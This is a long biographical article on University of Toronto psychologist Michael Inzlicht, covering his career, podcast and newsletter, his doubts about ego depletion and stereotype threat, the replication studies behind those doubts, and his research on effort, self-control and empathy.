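# Michael Inzlicht: career and research of a University of Toronto psychologist

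## Training, academic posts, podcast and newsletter

Michael Inzlicht (born 1972) is a Canadian social psychologist and a professor at the University of Toronto. He studies self-control, mental effort and empathy, and since 2023 he has also written about AI that produces expressions of empathy. Psychologists also know him for publicly doubting two lines of research on which he had built his career. One is stereotype threat, the claim that people perform worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group's ability. The other is ego depletion, the claim that exerting self-control on one task makes people worse at self-control on the next.

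Such doubts are rarer than one might expect. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) argue that science corrects itself less efficiently than its reputation suggests, partly because researchers do not weigh new evidence dispassionately. Inzlicht's change of mind brought him readers outside the field. His *News* page lists March 2016 pieces in *The Atlantic*, *Slate* and *The Globe and Mail* about psychologists' failure to reproduce well-known results. Later coverage focuses more on everyday life. In August 2024, *The Guardian*, CNN and *The Washington Post* reported his research on why scrolling through online videos makes people more bored, and in January 2025 *The New York Times* quoted him in a story about a woman in love with ChatGPT.

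### Education and posts

Inzlicht first planned to become a dentist, so he studied the hard sciences at McGill University in Montreal, he told the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) in an interview. He finished a B.Sc. in anatomical sciences there in 1994, with a minor in psychology. In his last year he realised that only the money attracted him to dentistry. He worked briefly, travelled, and returned to McGill for more psychology classes, including Donald Taylor's introduction to social psychology. Taylor's lectures on prejudice made the deepest impression on him. Inzlicht (2026) writes in *My P-Hacking Felt Like Truth* that he had not realised until then that a large part of a discipline studied discrimination in the hope of remedying it.

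Inzlicht did his graduate work at Brown University, where Talia Ben-Zeev supervised his master's degree (1999) and his PhD in experimental psychology (2001). His CV lists his dissertation as *Stereotype threat and women and math*. From 2001 to 2004 he was a postdoctoral fellow at New York University with Joshua Aronson, one of the psychologists who had introduced the idea of stereotype threat. He first heard the term "ego depletion" there in 2002, according to University of Toronto Magazine's *Ghost Effects*.

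His first faculty job, at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, lasted a year. In 2005 he moved to the University of Toronto Scarborough, where he has stayed since, becoming an associate professor in 2010 and a full professor in 2015. In 2013 he added a cross-appointment at the university's Rotman School of Management. His research grants roughly reflect how his interests changed over these years. In 2008 Canada's federal funding council for the social sciences paid for a project on how stereotype threat affects self-control and decision-making. The same council gave him about $317,000 in 2014 for a project called *What is ego depletion?*, and about $282,000 in 2019 to test whether lapses of self-control are a by-product of how people deal with boredom.

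Both appointments continue; the University of Toronto department page for 2026 lists him as a professor at Scarborough with a cross-appointment at Rotman. More recently, he became a research lead at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which works on the development and governance of powerful technologies such as AI. The institute announced him as one of two new research leads for 2025–26 in *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects*. Research leads help set the institute's direction while running their own projects. His is about AI as therapist, companion and coach, and he committed to holding a conference on the subject and producing a white paper from it. In November 2026, after that academic year had ended, the website of his Work and Play Lab still listed research lead among his current roles.

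Inzlicht's "about" page still lists him as a Research Excellence Faculty Scholar, but he held that award from the Scarborough campus from 2016 to 2019.

### Laboratory, editing and prizes

The Work and Play Lab is named for the two halves of Inzlicht's research. "Work" covers effort, self-control, empathy and newer studies of AI. "Play" covers leisure activities such as social media, puzzles and recreational cannabis. According to the University of Toronto Scarborough, the lab posts its data and materials publicly and regularly repeats earlier studies to see whether the results hold. One of the lab's postdoctoral fellows, Reza H. Mogavi, holds a fellowship in AI safety from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

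Inzlicht was an associate editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* from 2011 to 2016, then of *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, and from 2018 of *Psychological Science*. He edited two books, *Stereotype Threat* (2012, with Toni Schmader) and *Social Neuroscience* (2016, with Eddie Harmon-Jones). He ranked among the top 1% of psychologists by citations each year from 2022 to 2025.

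His two main prizes both come from SPSP, the field's large professional society. The Daniel M. Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize goes to the article or book chapter that SPSP judges to make the most innovative theoretical contribution to social or personality psychology. SPSP's *Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize* page lists two winning papers for 2015, including *Why self-control seems (but may not be) limited*, by Inzlicht, Brandon Schmeichel and C. Neil Macrae, which attributes lapses of self-control to shifting priorities rather than to a supply that runs out. He received the Carol and Ed Diener Award in Social Psychology in 2025, after he had publicly turned against much of the research that the 2015 paper's theory set out to explain. The Diener Award recognises work over a longer period. Under the rules in SPSP's *2026 Diener Award in Psychology*, candidates should be roughly 15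 to 25 years past their first appointment and have made significant contributions to the field.

### Two Psychologists Four Beers

In 2018, Inzlicht and his friend Yoel Inbar, also a psychologist, started the podcast *Two Psychologists Four Beers*, in which they try to get through four beers while discussing news and controversies in science and academia. The podcast's *Episode Archive* dates the first episode to 19 May. In his launch post, *In Search of the Campus Free Speech Crisis*, Inzlicht promised listeners that the hosts would slowly get mildly drunk. In that episode, they discussed whether universities really had a free speech crisis and what they themselves felt comfortable saying on campus.

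The official listing names three creators, but the hosts have changed over time. By the spring of 2022 the regular hosts were Inbar and Alexa Tullett, a University of Alabama psychologist who had written several papers with Inzlicht. Inzlicht returned that June to join them for an episode on social media. The show later stopped for nearly a year, then resumed in July 2024 with *We Are So Back*, in which Inzlicht joined Inbar. That December, the Two Psychologists Four Beers account on Bluesky called him an "occasional co-host", and he still appears a few times a year. Inbar now hosts most episodes with a guest.

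The podcast's fourth episode, *The Replication Crisis Gets Personal*, from July 2018, probably best shows how it handles a dispute. The hosts asked why psychology seemed to have split, with some younger academics trying to reform it and more senior ones suggesting that others had overstated the problems. They then discussed how researchers cope with the possibility that their own work will not hold up. The hosts called the episode their most emotional so far, and its tags on the Two Psychologists Four Beers site include ego depletion and stereotype threat.

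A November 2025 episode was more combative. An editorial in *Nature Reviews Psychology* had encouraged authors to add a "citation diversity statement" to their articles, saying that they had tried to cite a diverse group of researchers. Inzlicht had already attacked the idea on LinkedIn. He and Inbar went through their objections on the show and also discussed the strongest case for the editorial, according to the *Two Psychologists Four Beers* notes by Inbar, Inzlicht and Tullett. Opponents also appear as guests. In June 2026, Molly Crockett, a cognitive scientist known as an AI sceptic, came on and discussed, among other things, her disagreements with Inzlicht about empathic AI.

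### Speak Now Regret Later

Inzlicht started his newsletter, *Speak Now Regret Later*, in the autumn of 2024, with a sabbatical year ahead of him. The name refers to his habit of impulsively stating strong opinions and wondering the next morning whether he really said that. In his first post, he set a goal of one essay a week for a year, which he met. *This Substack Really Tied My Sabbatical Together*, dated 1 October 2025, was the 53rd instalment, and by then the newsletter had more than 3,000 subscribers. After he returned to teaching, the pace fell to about one essay a fortnight, with occasional guest posts, several of them by his doctoral student Victória Oldemburgo de Mello.

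In "Regret Now", a recurring feature for paying subscribers, he revisits things he wishes he had written differently. He started it within weeks of the launch with *Regret Now (Vol I)* and advertised it as monthly, but the ninth instalment, *My Field Is Lousy With Shoddy Science. I Still Defend It* (2026), opens with an apology for a nine-month gap.

He writes about politics, Jewish identity, drinking and academic conferences, but he often returns to whether psychologists can trust their own literature. In *My Year Moderating the Psychology Wars* (2025), he recalls moderating a Facebook group in 2016 where social psychologists fought over failed replications, and calls that year the worst of his academic life. In *A Dean Told Me She’d Rather Not Tenure Social Psychologists* (2026), he says he would like to drop the subject, but a visit to Ohio State University persuaded him that it was still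 unsettled. Two months later, he wrote about his own p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. In *When Bad Research Feels Good*, a passage on his website, he suspects that being on the right side of history had served him as "a kind of moral cover".

### How false findings fill a literature

P-hacking means trying different ways of collecting or analysing data until a result is statistically significant. By convention, psychologists call a result significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Without inventing any data, a researcher might drop some participants, recruit a few more, or measure several things and report only one. Dorothy Bishop, in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, credits a 2011 paper by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, *False-positive psychology*, with drawing attention to how much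 room these choices leave for p-hacking.

Suppose that 200 laboratories each test for an effect that does not exist. Each compares two groups of fifty people and predicts which group will score lower. If every laboratory measures one outcome, about ten of them (5%) will get a significant result in the predicted direction by chance. If each laboratory instead measures five unrelated outcomes, the probability that none gives such a result is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 0.77. About 45 laboratories (23%) will then have at least one significant result, which they can report while leaving out the other outcomes.

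Publication bias makes this worse, because journals tend to publish significant results while null results tend to go unpublished. If the bias is complete, the 45 laboratories publish and the other 155 do not, so anyone who looks up the effect will find 45 experiments in its favour and none against.

Averaging the published results does not help either. Psychologists often express an effect size as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. In this example, with fifty people in each group, a difference has to reach about *d* = 0.33 to count as significant. All 45 published effects are therefore at least that large, and their average is larger still, even though the true effect is zero.

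Preregistration addresses p-hacking by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analyses before they collect or analyse the data. A laboratory that has named one of its five outcomes in advance again has a 5% chance of a false finding. If it reports a different outcome, readers can see the switch by comparing the article with the plan. But a preregistered study with a null result can still go unpublished.

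In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run the same preregistered experiment and pool the results, usually after a journal has agreed to publish them whatever they turn out to be. If twenty of the imaginary laboratories each tested a hundred people, their pooled estimate from 2,000 participants would be within about 0.09 of the true value 95% of the time. Together they could easily distinguish a real effect of 0.33 from zero, which one laboratory with a hundred participants cannot do reliably. But the laboratories test only one procedure, so a defender of the effect can always reply that a better procedure would have found it.

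Inzlicht has joined several such projects, and his list of replication papers includes large collaborations from 2021, 2024 and 2026. He and many others also co-wrote a 2016 replication of ego depletion, in which 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people, according to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*.

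## Ego depletion and stereotype threat: findings he came to doubt

Before the 2016 replication, few social psychologists doubted ego depletion. In the usual experiment, one group starts with a task that takes self-control and the other with an easier version of it. Both groups then do a second task that also takes self-control. If the first group does worse on it, researchers conclude that the effects of the earlier effort carried over. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, give the Stroop task as an example of a first task. Participants name the ink colour of printed words. In the hard version, the word "red" might appear in blue ink, so they have to hold back the urge to read it. In the easy version, the word and the ink match.

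Roy Baumeister, the social psychologist who introduced ego depletion with his colleagues in the 1990s, explained it with the resource model. Every act of self-control, whether refusing chocolate or staying calm, was thought to draw on and deplete the same limited inner supply. Inzlicht and Friese recall in *The Past, Present, and Future of Ego Depletion* that this breadth was much of the idea's appeal. Researchers soon connected ego depletion with drinking, cheating, racism and marital infidelity, and by 2019 about 600 studies appeared to support it.

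In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues averaged 198 comparisons from 83 published studies and found an effect size of *d* = 0.62, which means the average person in the depleted group does worse than about 73% of the other group.

### The process model

In 2007, Inzlicht and Jennifer Gutsell looked for signs of ego depletion in the brain. Some participants suppressed their emotions during an upsetting film, and then everyone did the Stroop task while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Those who had suppressed their emotions did worse, and their brains reacted less strongly when they made mistakes. Inzlicht later told University of Toronto Magazine that he had thought he was onto something big and wanted the whole world to know.

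Within a few years Inzlicht had turned against the resource model, though he did not yet doubt the effect itself. Nobody could say what the resource was, and the influential proposal that it was blood glucose failed under closer testing. In several studies that he and Friese cite, supposedly depleted people did fine on the second task if the experimenters paid them a small amount, told them that the research served a good cause, or were kind to them. These results are hard to explain if the people had run out of a resource.

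Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel published their process model in 2012. They proposed that exerting effort does not use up a limited supply of self-control, but shifts people's motivation and attention away from further work and towards things they would rather do. In this model, people remain able to control themselves but become less willing to. The article won a prize from a society for social cognition research, and a later version of the theory won Inzlicht the Wegner prize. In both versions, Inzlicht and his coauthors assumed that the effect they were explaining was real.

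Baumeister also revised his theory to say that depleted people still have energy but hold it back. In *The Future of Ego Depletion Research*, a 2016 debate, Baumeister and Inzlicht found that they then disagreed about little. Both thought that people withhold effort after the first task. Baumeister thought they do so to save energy, whereas Inzlicht thought that a person with many goals needs some signal to drop one before the others suffer. Baumeister objected that participants in these experiments have already switched to something else by the second task, so the signal should have served its purpose. Inzlicht suggested that effort might make all work seem less worthwhile, but admitted that his account had gaps.

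He also conceded that most studies that measured motivation before the second task had found no drop in it. Against these, he cited one preregistered experiment of his own, in which people who had already exerted themselves became somewhat more inclined to avoid effort. He said that if studies kept finding no drop in motivation, his model was wrong, though that would not make the resource model right.

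### "Reckoning with the Past"

By then the effect was in doubt. In 2011 Inzlicht had read *False-positive psychology*, a paper on p-hacking, and begun to question his early experiments. One had divided 42 participants into four groups, and he told University of Toronto Magazine that this was far too few people to reliably detect even a real effect.

From 2014, Evan Carter and Michael McCullough re-examined the 2010 meta-analysis, which had included no unpublished studies. Its largest study, with about 500 participants, had found an effect of only 0.18. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small studies with null results went unpublished. Some statistical corrections for this bias put the true effect near 0.2, others near zero. Inzlicht, who did not trust the corrections either, co-wrote a critique of them in 2015 and argued that preregistered replications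 would settle the matter better.

Hagger, who had led the 2010 meta-analysis and still defended the effect, also led the 2016 replication that Inzlicht co-wrote. Before it began, 22 of the 23 laboratories predicted that they would find ego depletion, but the pooled effect was close to zero (*d* = 0.04).

Inzlicht responded on his blog on 29 February 2016, in *Reckoning with the Past*, before the replication appeared in print. He had spent nearly a decade on ego depletion and owed most of his speaking invitations to it, and he now wondered whether he had been "chasing puffs of smoke". Only three of the laboratories had found a significant effect, one of them in the wrong direction. He explained the hundreds of earlier positive findings by arguing that researchers can p-hack without knowing it, and that nobody knows how many null results are unpublished. It frightened him that honest people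 could fill a literature with errors this way. He said he did not know what he should stop teaching his undergraduates.

The post was gloomier than his considered view. In it he wrote that there was still plenty of evidence for fatigue. In the debate with Baumeister later that year, he said he still believed depletion was real but had lost confidence in the laboratory effect. By January 2018, according to University of Toronto Magazine, he had almost given up on capturing depletion in an experiment.

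### Baumeister's objection to the tasks

In the debate, Baumeister called the 2016 replication a single poor study that had failed about twenty times over. In the original task, which he had designed, people first spent several minutes crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then got a new rule that made them override the habit. The replication used a computerised version without the habit-forming stage. He argued that if this version never depleted anyone, the laboratories had not tested the theory. Junhua Dang, then at Lund University, made much the same criticism in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016). He also pointed out that the original text had been hard to read and so had demanded closer attention.

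The two sides disagree about who chose the task. Discover reported that Hagger and his colleague Nikos Chatzisarantis said they had followed Baumeister's recommendation. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister writes that the team turned down every procedure he suggested because it wanted something quick that a computer could run. He then passed on a task that a colleague had found and that he knew nothing about. He thinks choosing a quick task was a mistake, because ego depletion is a kind of fatigue and a short task does not tire people much.

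Inzlicht agreed that the replication was far from perfect. But he argued that its failure should change people's minds at least somewhat, because experts on self-control had read the procedure in advance and expected it to work. The complaint about short tasks also applies to the older literature. Inzlicht estimated that the typical first task in the 2010 meta-analysis lasted five to seven minutes, and some lasted about one minute. Those studies had reported effects, yet when a French team had about 60 people do demanding mental work for six hours, their performance on that work barely changed. Inzlicht could not understand how both findings could be true.

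Baumeister also continues to argue that if hundreds of positive findings were only luck, just as many studies should show people doing better when depleted, and almost none do. This assumes that researchers would publish a lucky result in either direction, but most of them were looking for a drop in performance.

### A second replication

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) was a replication that addressed some of Baumeister's complaints. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with him on ego depletion, led it with Schmeichel, and Inzlicht's laboratory took part. The researchers asked specialists for tasks that represented the theory well, then let the laboratories choose between the favourites.

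Twenty laboratories used the letter-crossing task on paper, with the habit-forming stage restored. Participants first crossed out every "e" for up to seven minutes. For up to eight more minutes, one group kept the same rule while the other followed a harder one. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures, most of which were impossible to trace, and the experimenters recorded how long they persisted and how many attempts they made. At the other sixteen laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". All participants at these laboratories then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

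The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. After excluding about 30% of them under rules set in advance, Vohs and colleagues found an effect of *d* = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Inzlicht's own laboratory, with 63 usable participants, found 0.13, with a much wider interval from −0.37 to 0.62. With nobody excluded, the pooled effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor made one multi-lab team, evidently this one, bury its significant result in an online supplement. But the published abstract reports both the 0.06 and the 0.08, and 0.08 is about an eighth of the 2010 estimate.

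Participants found the harder versions of the tasks far more effortful (*d* = 1.64), so it is difficult to argue that the tasks were too easy to require self-control. But participants felt only a little more tired (*d* = 0.24), and an exploratory analysis suggested a larger depletion effect among those who reported more fatigue. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a few minutes of self-control do much harm, but it could not show the effects of exerting self-control for hours.

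The result was also evidence against Inzlicht and Schmeichel's process model. The team had preregistered a test of the model's prediction that depleted participants would report less motivation for the second task, but they did not (*d* = 0.04). Participants rated their own motivation after finishing, so they might not have noticed a change in it. Still, Inzlicht had said in 2016 that this kind of result would count against him.

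### Dang's longer task

Dang kept looking for a procedure that produced the effect. In *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, Dang, Barker and colleagues tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found a small effect of 0.10. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the first task much longer. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, in which a cue flashes on one side of the screen and they must look the other way. They then did a Go/No-Go task, which requires responding quickly to most signals but holding back on a few. Across 14 laboratory and online samples totaling 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no sign of variation between samples.

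Baumeister declared the case settled. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht found the result about as convincing as psychology gets, and disclosed that he had once written a methods paper with Dang and hosted him at his laboratory for about a month. But he thought the result showed ordinary fatigue rather than ego depletion. The original theory held that brief acts, such as resisting a cookie, use up a special resource, and some of its proponents had insisted that this was not just fatigue. Researchers had known for a century that long effort tires people. Hospital staff wash their hands less often late in a shift, and doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics at the end of the day. Inzlicht argued that forty minutes of hard concentration belongs with these cases.

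The new result therefore does not validate the older studies, which number over 1,000. Most of them used short tasks like those that had failed to produce the effect in the large replications. An experiment in which people worked for 30 minutes and then did something else does not support the claim that five minutes of self-control makes people more prejudiced. Inzlicht wants researchers to test each such claim again, with about 320 participants per study if they use Dang's method.

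Inzlicht seems right about this, and he and Baumeister are now closer than their essays suggest. Baumeister himself calls ego depletion a kind of fatigue, and Inzlicht welcomes the convergence. Dang's team did not establish why performance fell. Either a shrinking resource or a growing reluctance to work could explain the result. Both tasks also involved holding back a quick response, so the study is a weak test of whether effort in one area weakens self-control in quite different ones. Baumeister's complaint that computer-run tasks are to blame for many failed replications in social psychology also looks weaker, because the largest effect in a multi-lab test of ego depletion came from such tasks.

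### Stereotype threat

Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the term "stereotype threat" in a 1995 paper on the test performance of Black students. Inzlicht applied the idea to women and mathematics. In an experiment he published with Talia Ben-Zeev in 2000, people took a difficult test in groups of three. Women did worse in mathematics when the other two people were men than when both were women, while men did equally well either way. In a second experiment, even one man in the group lowered women's scores somewhat. No one had mentioned a stereotype, so Inzlicht and Ben-Zeev concluded that the mix of men and women in a room could be threatening by itself.

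In a 2006 paper with Aronson and another colleague, he linked his two subjects by arguing that coping with prejudice uses up self-control. The book he edited with Toni Schmader in 2012 gathered research on how stereotype threat works and what might reduce it. He also signed a brief to the US Supreme Court that cited the effect. In *Reckoning with the Past*, he wrote that he felt like a traitor for doubting it.

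His doubts grew with the failed replications. In one of the most important, Andrea Stoevenbelt and colleagues repeated an experiment on women's mathematics performance that Schmader had co-authored. They followed a plan that a journal had reviewed in advance, and did not reproduce the result. Inzlicht began an essay on the subject in the autumn of 2024 with "Another day, another idol falls." He admitted that many researchers in the field, himself included, had p-hacked, and he called some of their practices borderline dishonest. He suggests a motive in a later essay, *When Bad Research Feels Good*, where he writes that his conclusions were "what the good guys already believed" and that a scientist who sets out to push the world in one direction serves a cause and no longer the truth. Readers therefore cannot take the published significance tests from those years at face value, although none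 of this shows that the 2000 result is false.

### The exchange with Mary Murphy

In early 2026, the psychologists Dominic Packer and Jay Van Bavel republished the essay in their newsletter as "The Downfall of Stereotype Threat". Mary Murphy has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years and wrote a chapter for Inzlicht's book. She had just seen him receive the Diener Award, partly for his work on the subject. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, she called the republication unfair to researchers in the field, who had not had a chance to respond.

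Murphy's main point is that stereotype threat is the worry that others will judge one through a stereotype, and that poor performance is only one possible consequence. The theory predicts lower scores when that worry is active, the test matters to the person and the questions are hard enough to strain their abilities. On an easy test, people may do better because they want to prove the stereotype wrong. She says many failed replications did not meet these conditions. She adds that society has changed since the 1990s, partly because schools took the research seriously. She cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's math scores has weakened over time, while the effect on Black people's performance appears to persist.

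She also points to newer evidence. With her former student Katie Kroeper and others, she published nine studies with more than 8,500 participants, which validated a questionnaire about such worries and found them in nearly every social group. Programmes that help students see their identity as a strength have also improved motivation and grades. A commenter on her post, who had helped develop the theory, argued that such programmes had tested the theory from the start and that Inzlicht was wrong to leave them out. The commenter had reviewed Stoevenbelt's replication and recommended publishing it, but wrote that the outcome looks less clear when participants are selected as in the original study, which Schmader had asked for beforehand.

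Inzlicht replied briefly on 18 March in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?* (2026). He said that some of Murphy's arguments deserved a serious answer, which he might write later. But he wondered when the subject had shifted from gaps in test scores to how people feel in uncomfortable rooms. He wrote that those feelings matter, but called them "vibes".

Murphy and Inzlicht are partly arguing about different claims. Murphy has good evidence that people worry about stereotypes, and Inzlicht does not deny it. But her questionnaire cannot show that the worry lowers anyone's score, which his 2000 experiment seemed to show and which made the theory famous. Successful programmes are better evidence, but a programme that makes students feel welcome could raise grades for other reasons. Her conditions for a fair test are reasonable, provided researchers check them before seeing the results and not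 only after a failure. A large preregistered study of Black students' test performance, which both critics and defenders are waiting for, should be more informative than another argument about the old experiments.

### Schimmack's check of Inzlicht's papers

Inzlicht's admissions raise the question of whether his later work is any better. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto Mississauga, examined this in 2019 on his blog, Replication Index. He used z-curve, a statistical method he developed with Jerry Brunner. It uses the distribution of the strength of evidence across many published tests to estimate how many of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. It also estimates how many significant results a researcher should have obtained. A surplus over that number suggests p-hacking or missing null results.

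Schimmack compared Inzlicht's articles up to 2012 with those published afterwards. In the earlier articles, 64% of the reported results were significant, although Schimmack estimated using z-curve, a statistical method, that only 26% should have been. In the later ones, 49% were significant, and he no longer found clear evidence of selection for significance. The estimated chance that a significant result would replicate rose from 47% to 68%. He attributed the change mostly to Inzlicht reporting more null results, and partly to studies with a better chance of detecting real effects.

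These estimates are rough. The 95% intervals for replicability, 36–59% and 57–78%, overlap slightly. The expected share of significant results after 2012 could be anywhere from 7% to 64%, so the analysis could have missed a fair amount of selection. It also mixed the tests that mattered most to each article with incidental ones, and Schimmack did not rerun any of the experiments. For later results that only just reached significance, with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05, his main estimate of replicability was 30%. His average was 68%, still short of the 80% that methodologists recommend.

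## Research on self-control, effort and empathy

The process model did badly in the 2021 replication, but Inzlicht has kept its central idea, that people who stop exerting themselves have usually decided that going on is not worth it. This idea does not depend on ego depletion being real, and his later research applies it to all kinds of effort. In this account, people weigh the effort a task takes against what they expect to gain, and do the work if the gain seems to outweigh the effort.

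### Temptation and willpower in daily life

If people give up on effort so easily, effort may be a poor way to reach long-term goals. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017), in *What's So Great About Self-Control*, followed 159 first-year students at McGill through an autumn semester. Each student named four goals, such as learning French or getting a certain grade average. Three weeks later, the students spent a week answering surveys sent by text message five times a day. The surveys asked whether they had just felt a desire, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with each goal, and how hard they had tried to resist it. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht multiplied strength by conflict to get a temptation score, so a craving for crisps counted only if it conflicted with one of the student's goals. The students reported a desire in 2,323 of 3,615 surveys. At the end of the semester, 107 students rated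 their progress.

Students who felt stronger temptations made less progress. A student one standard deviation above average in temptation would be about half a standard deviation below average in progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.98. How hard students tried to resist made no detectable difference to their progress, and a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without resistance by about 24 to 1. Students with stronger temptations also felt more exhausted at night, whether or not they had resisted.

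The finding about temptation is less secure than the paper's conclusions suggest. The interval almost reaches zero, and a third of the students did not complete the final survey. When Milyavskaya and Inzlicht compared each student's four goals with one another, the goals with stronger temptations did no worse than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that temptation causes failure. The British Psychological Society also pointed out that the students reported everything themselves. A student having a bad semester might report both more temptation and less progress, although the results held when the analysis controlled for neuroticism.

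Willpower seems to help somewhat in the moment. A press report quoted on Michael Inzlicht's website says he found that people succeed about half the time when they use willpower and about a third of the time when they do not. The figures probably come from a 2021 *Journal of Personality* study by Milyavskaya, Blair Saunders and Inzlicht. Inzlicht and Friese cite that study in *Willpower is overrated*, a commentary from the same year, as evidence that resistance worked less than half the time when people tried it.

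Other researchers have found willpower more dependable. According to Chicago Booth's *Desire Dilemmas*, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found that people gave in only 17% of the time when they tried to resist a desire. Comparing a half with a third may also understate the effect of willpower. The McGill students tried harder when a temptation was stronger, so people probably use willpower on the more difficult occasions.

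Trying harder is therefore a reasonable way to resist a plate of biscuits, but a poor plan for a whole semester. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht recommend removing temptations from one's surroundings instead. Inzlicht and Brent Roberts, a personality psychologist at the University of Illinois, argue that conscientious people spend less time than others restraining their desires. They also argue that willpower training sometimes helps, but that the gains tend to fade. Inzlicht told the University of Illinois News Bureau that willpower is "fragile, unreliable and weak".

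Wenzel et al. (2026) found independent support for this in *Beyond Resistance*, a reanalysis of 32,049 reports from 559 people. Those high in self-control had fewer desires that clashed with their goals. But neither they nor Milyavskaya and Inzlicht tested the effect of removing temptations. People who feel few temptations may simply want different things, so clearing the biscuits out of the house might not make someone else feel less tempted.

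This was another change of mind for Inzlicht. In *The Self-Control Industrial Complex*, Inzlicht (2025) admits that he had been one of the "merchants of self-control", though not a very successful one, since book agents never answered his emails.

### The effort paradox

In 2018, Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola gave the name "effort paradox" to people's tendency to avoid effort yet also value it and what it produces. They defined effort as increasing mental or physical activity to reach a goal. Effort differs from a task's objective difficulty, since two people can face the same arithmetic problem and only one of them might try to solve it.

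In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an animal with two routes to the same reward gradually learns to take the less laborious one. People treat mental work similarly. In an experiment that Wouter Kool and colleagues introduced in 2010, people repeatedly choose between two decks of cards, one of which leads to more demanding tasks, and tend to prefer the easier deck. The longer they work, the more they avoid effort.

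Yet people also run marathons and do crosswords for fun. *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) reviews several reasons why effort might add value. Leon Festinger proposed one in 1961, based on his theory of cognitive dissonance. Working hard for a small reward is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that the result was worth it. This explains why someone might treasure a wobbly bookcase they built themselves, but not why they would choose to build it. Inzlicht and colleagues turn to learning to explain that choice. Cultures teach people to admire hard work, and if effort has often led to rewards, people may come to find the effort itself rewarding.

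They then consider three ways of resolving the paradox. The first is that no paradox exists, because people who seem to seek effort are only seeking rewards. A crossword solver wants the satisfaction of finishing and would gladly get it with less work. The second is that people feel good about an outcome and mistakenly credit the effort that led to it. The third is that the two attitudes might work together, with the dislike of effort preventing exhaustion and the liking for it keeping people from giving up too soon. The reward-seeking view is difficult to rule out, because its defenders can redescribe almost any apparent taste for effort as a taste for a hidden reward. To test it, researchers would need to vary effort while holding the outcome fixed.

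The laboratory's more recent studies look at what effort does for people. In 2025, Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Inzlicht published *Experimental Evidence That Exerting Effort Increases Meaning* in the journal *Cognition*. The podcast Hidden Brain recommended it alongside the 2018 article. An experiment is useful because people also work harder at things they already find meaningful, so a correlation alone cannot show which comes first. Even if effort increases meaning, that would not settle the paradox, since meaning could itself be the reward people are after.

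People also differ in how much they get out of effort. Inzlicht calls people "joyful workers" if they find purpose in hard work that others do out of duty. In 12 studies with 1,957 participants, Emily Zohar and Inzlicht found that people worked harder when the social norm was high effort but did not ease off when it was low, according to Lewis's (2026) summary in *Inside the Mind*.

### The empathy selection task

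Inzlicht's best-known application of these ideas is to empathy, and he later drew on this work in his arguments about AI. Psychologists already knew that people avoid empathy when it might take their money or time or cause them distress. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, with Inzlicht as senior author, asked whether people would still avoid it if the only drawback was the mental effort.

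They adapted Kool's two decks into the empathy selection task. In the first study, 56 people recruited online made 40 choices between a deck labelled "Feel" and one labelled "Describe". After each choice they saw a photograph of a child refugee. "Feel" required them to try to feel what the child was feeling and write a sentence about it, while "Describe" required them to stay detached and write a sentence about the child's age and gender. They could not submit either answer for ten seconds, so choosing "Describe" did not let them finish sooner. Nobody asked them to donate or help.

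Participants chose empathy 33% of the time. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, the average was 35.5% of trials. The odds of choosing empathy fell by about 2% with each trial.

Cameron and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. To test whether people were avoiding empathy because writing about feelings is harder than writing down an age, they had both decks ask for three words about the person's emotion, and only one also asked participants to share it. People still chose that deck only 41% of the time. To test whether people were avoiding sadness, the researchers used photographs of strangers who looked happy, and people avoided empathy about as often. In another study, participants made hypothetical choices between decks that paid different amounts, and they wanted about 39 cents extra to empathize.

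Afterwards, participants rated the empathy deck as more effortful than the other deck (an effect size of 0.56) and more unpleasant (0.37), and they felt less successful at it (0.54). People who found empathy more effortful chose it less often, but this correlation (−0.23) accounts for only about 5% of the differences in people's choices. People who felt more competent at empathy chose it more often, and this correlation was stronger (0.39), accounting for about 15% of the differences.

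Two further studies manipulated that feeling. After participants had practiced, the experimenters told half of them that they had done better than 95% of people at the objective task but only 50% at empathy. This group later chose empathy 22% of the time in one study and 33% in the other. The other half, who got the reverse feedback, chose it 48% and 51% of the time.

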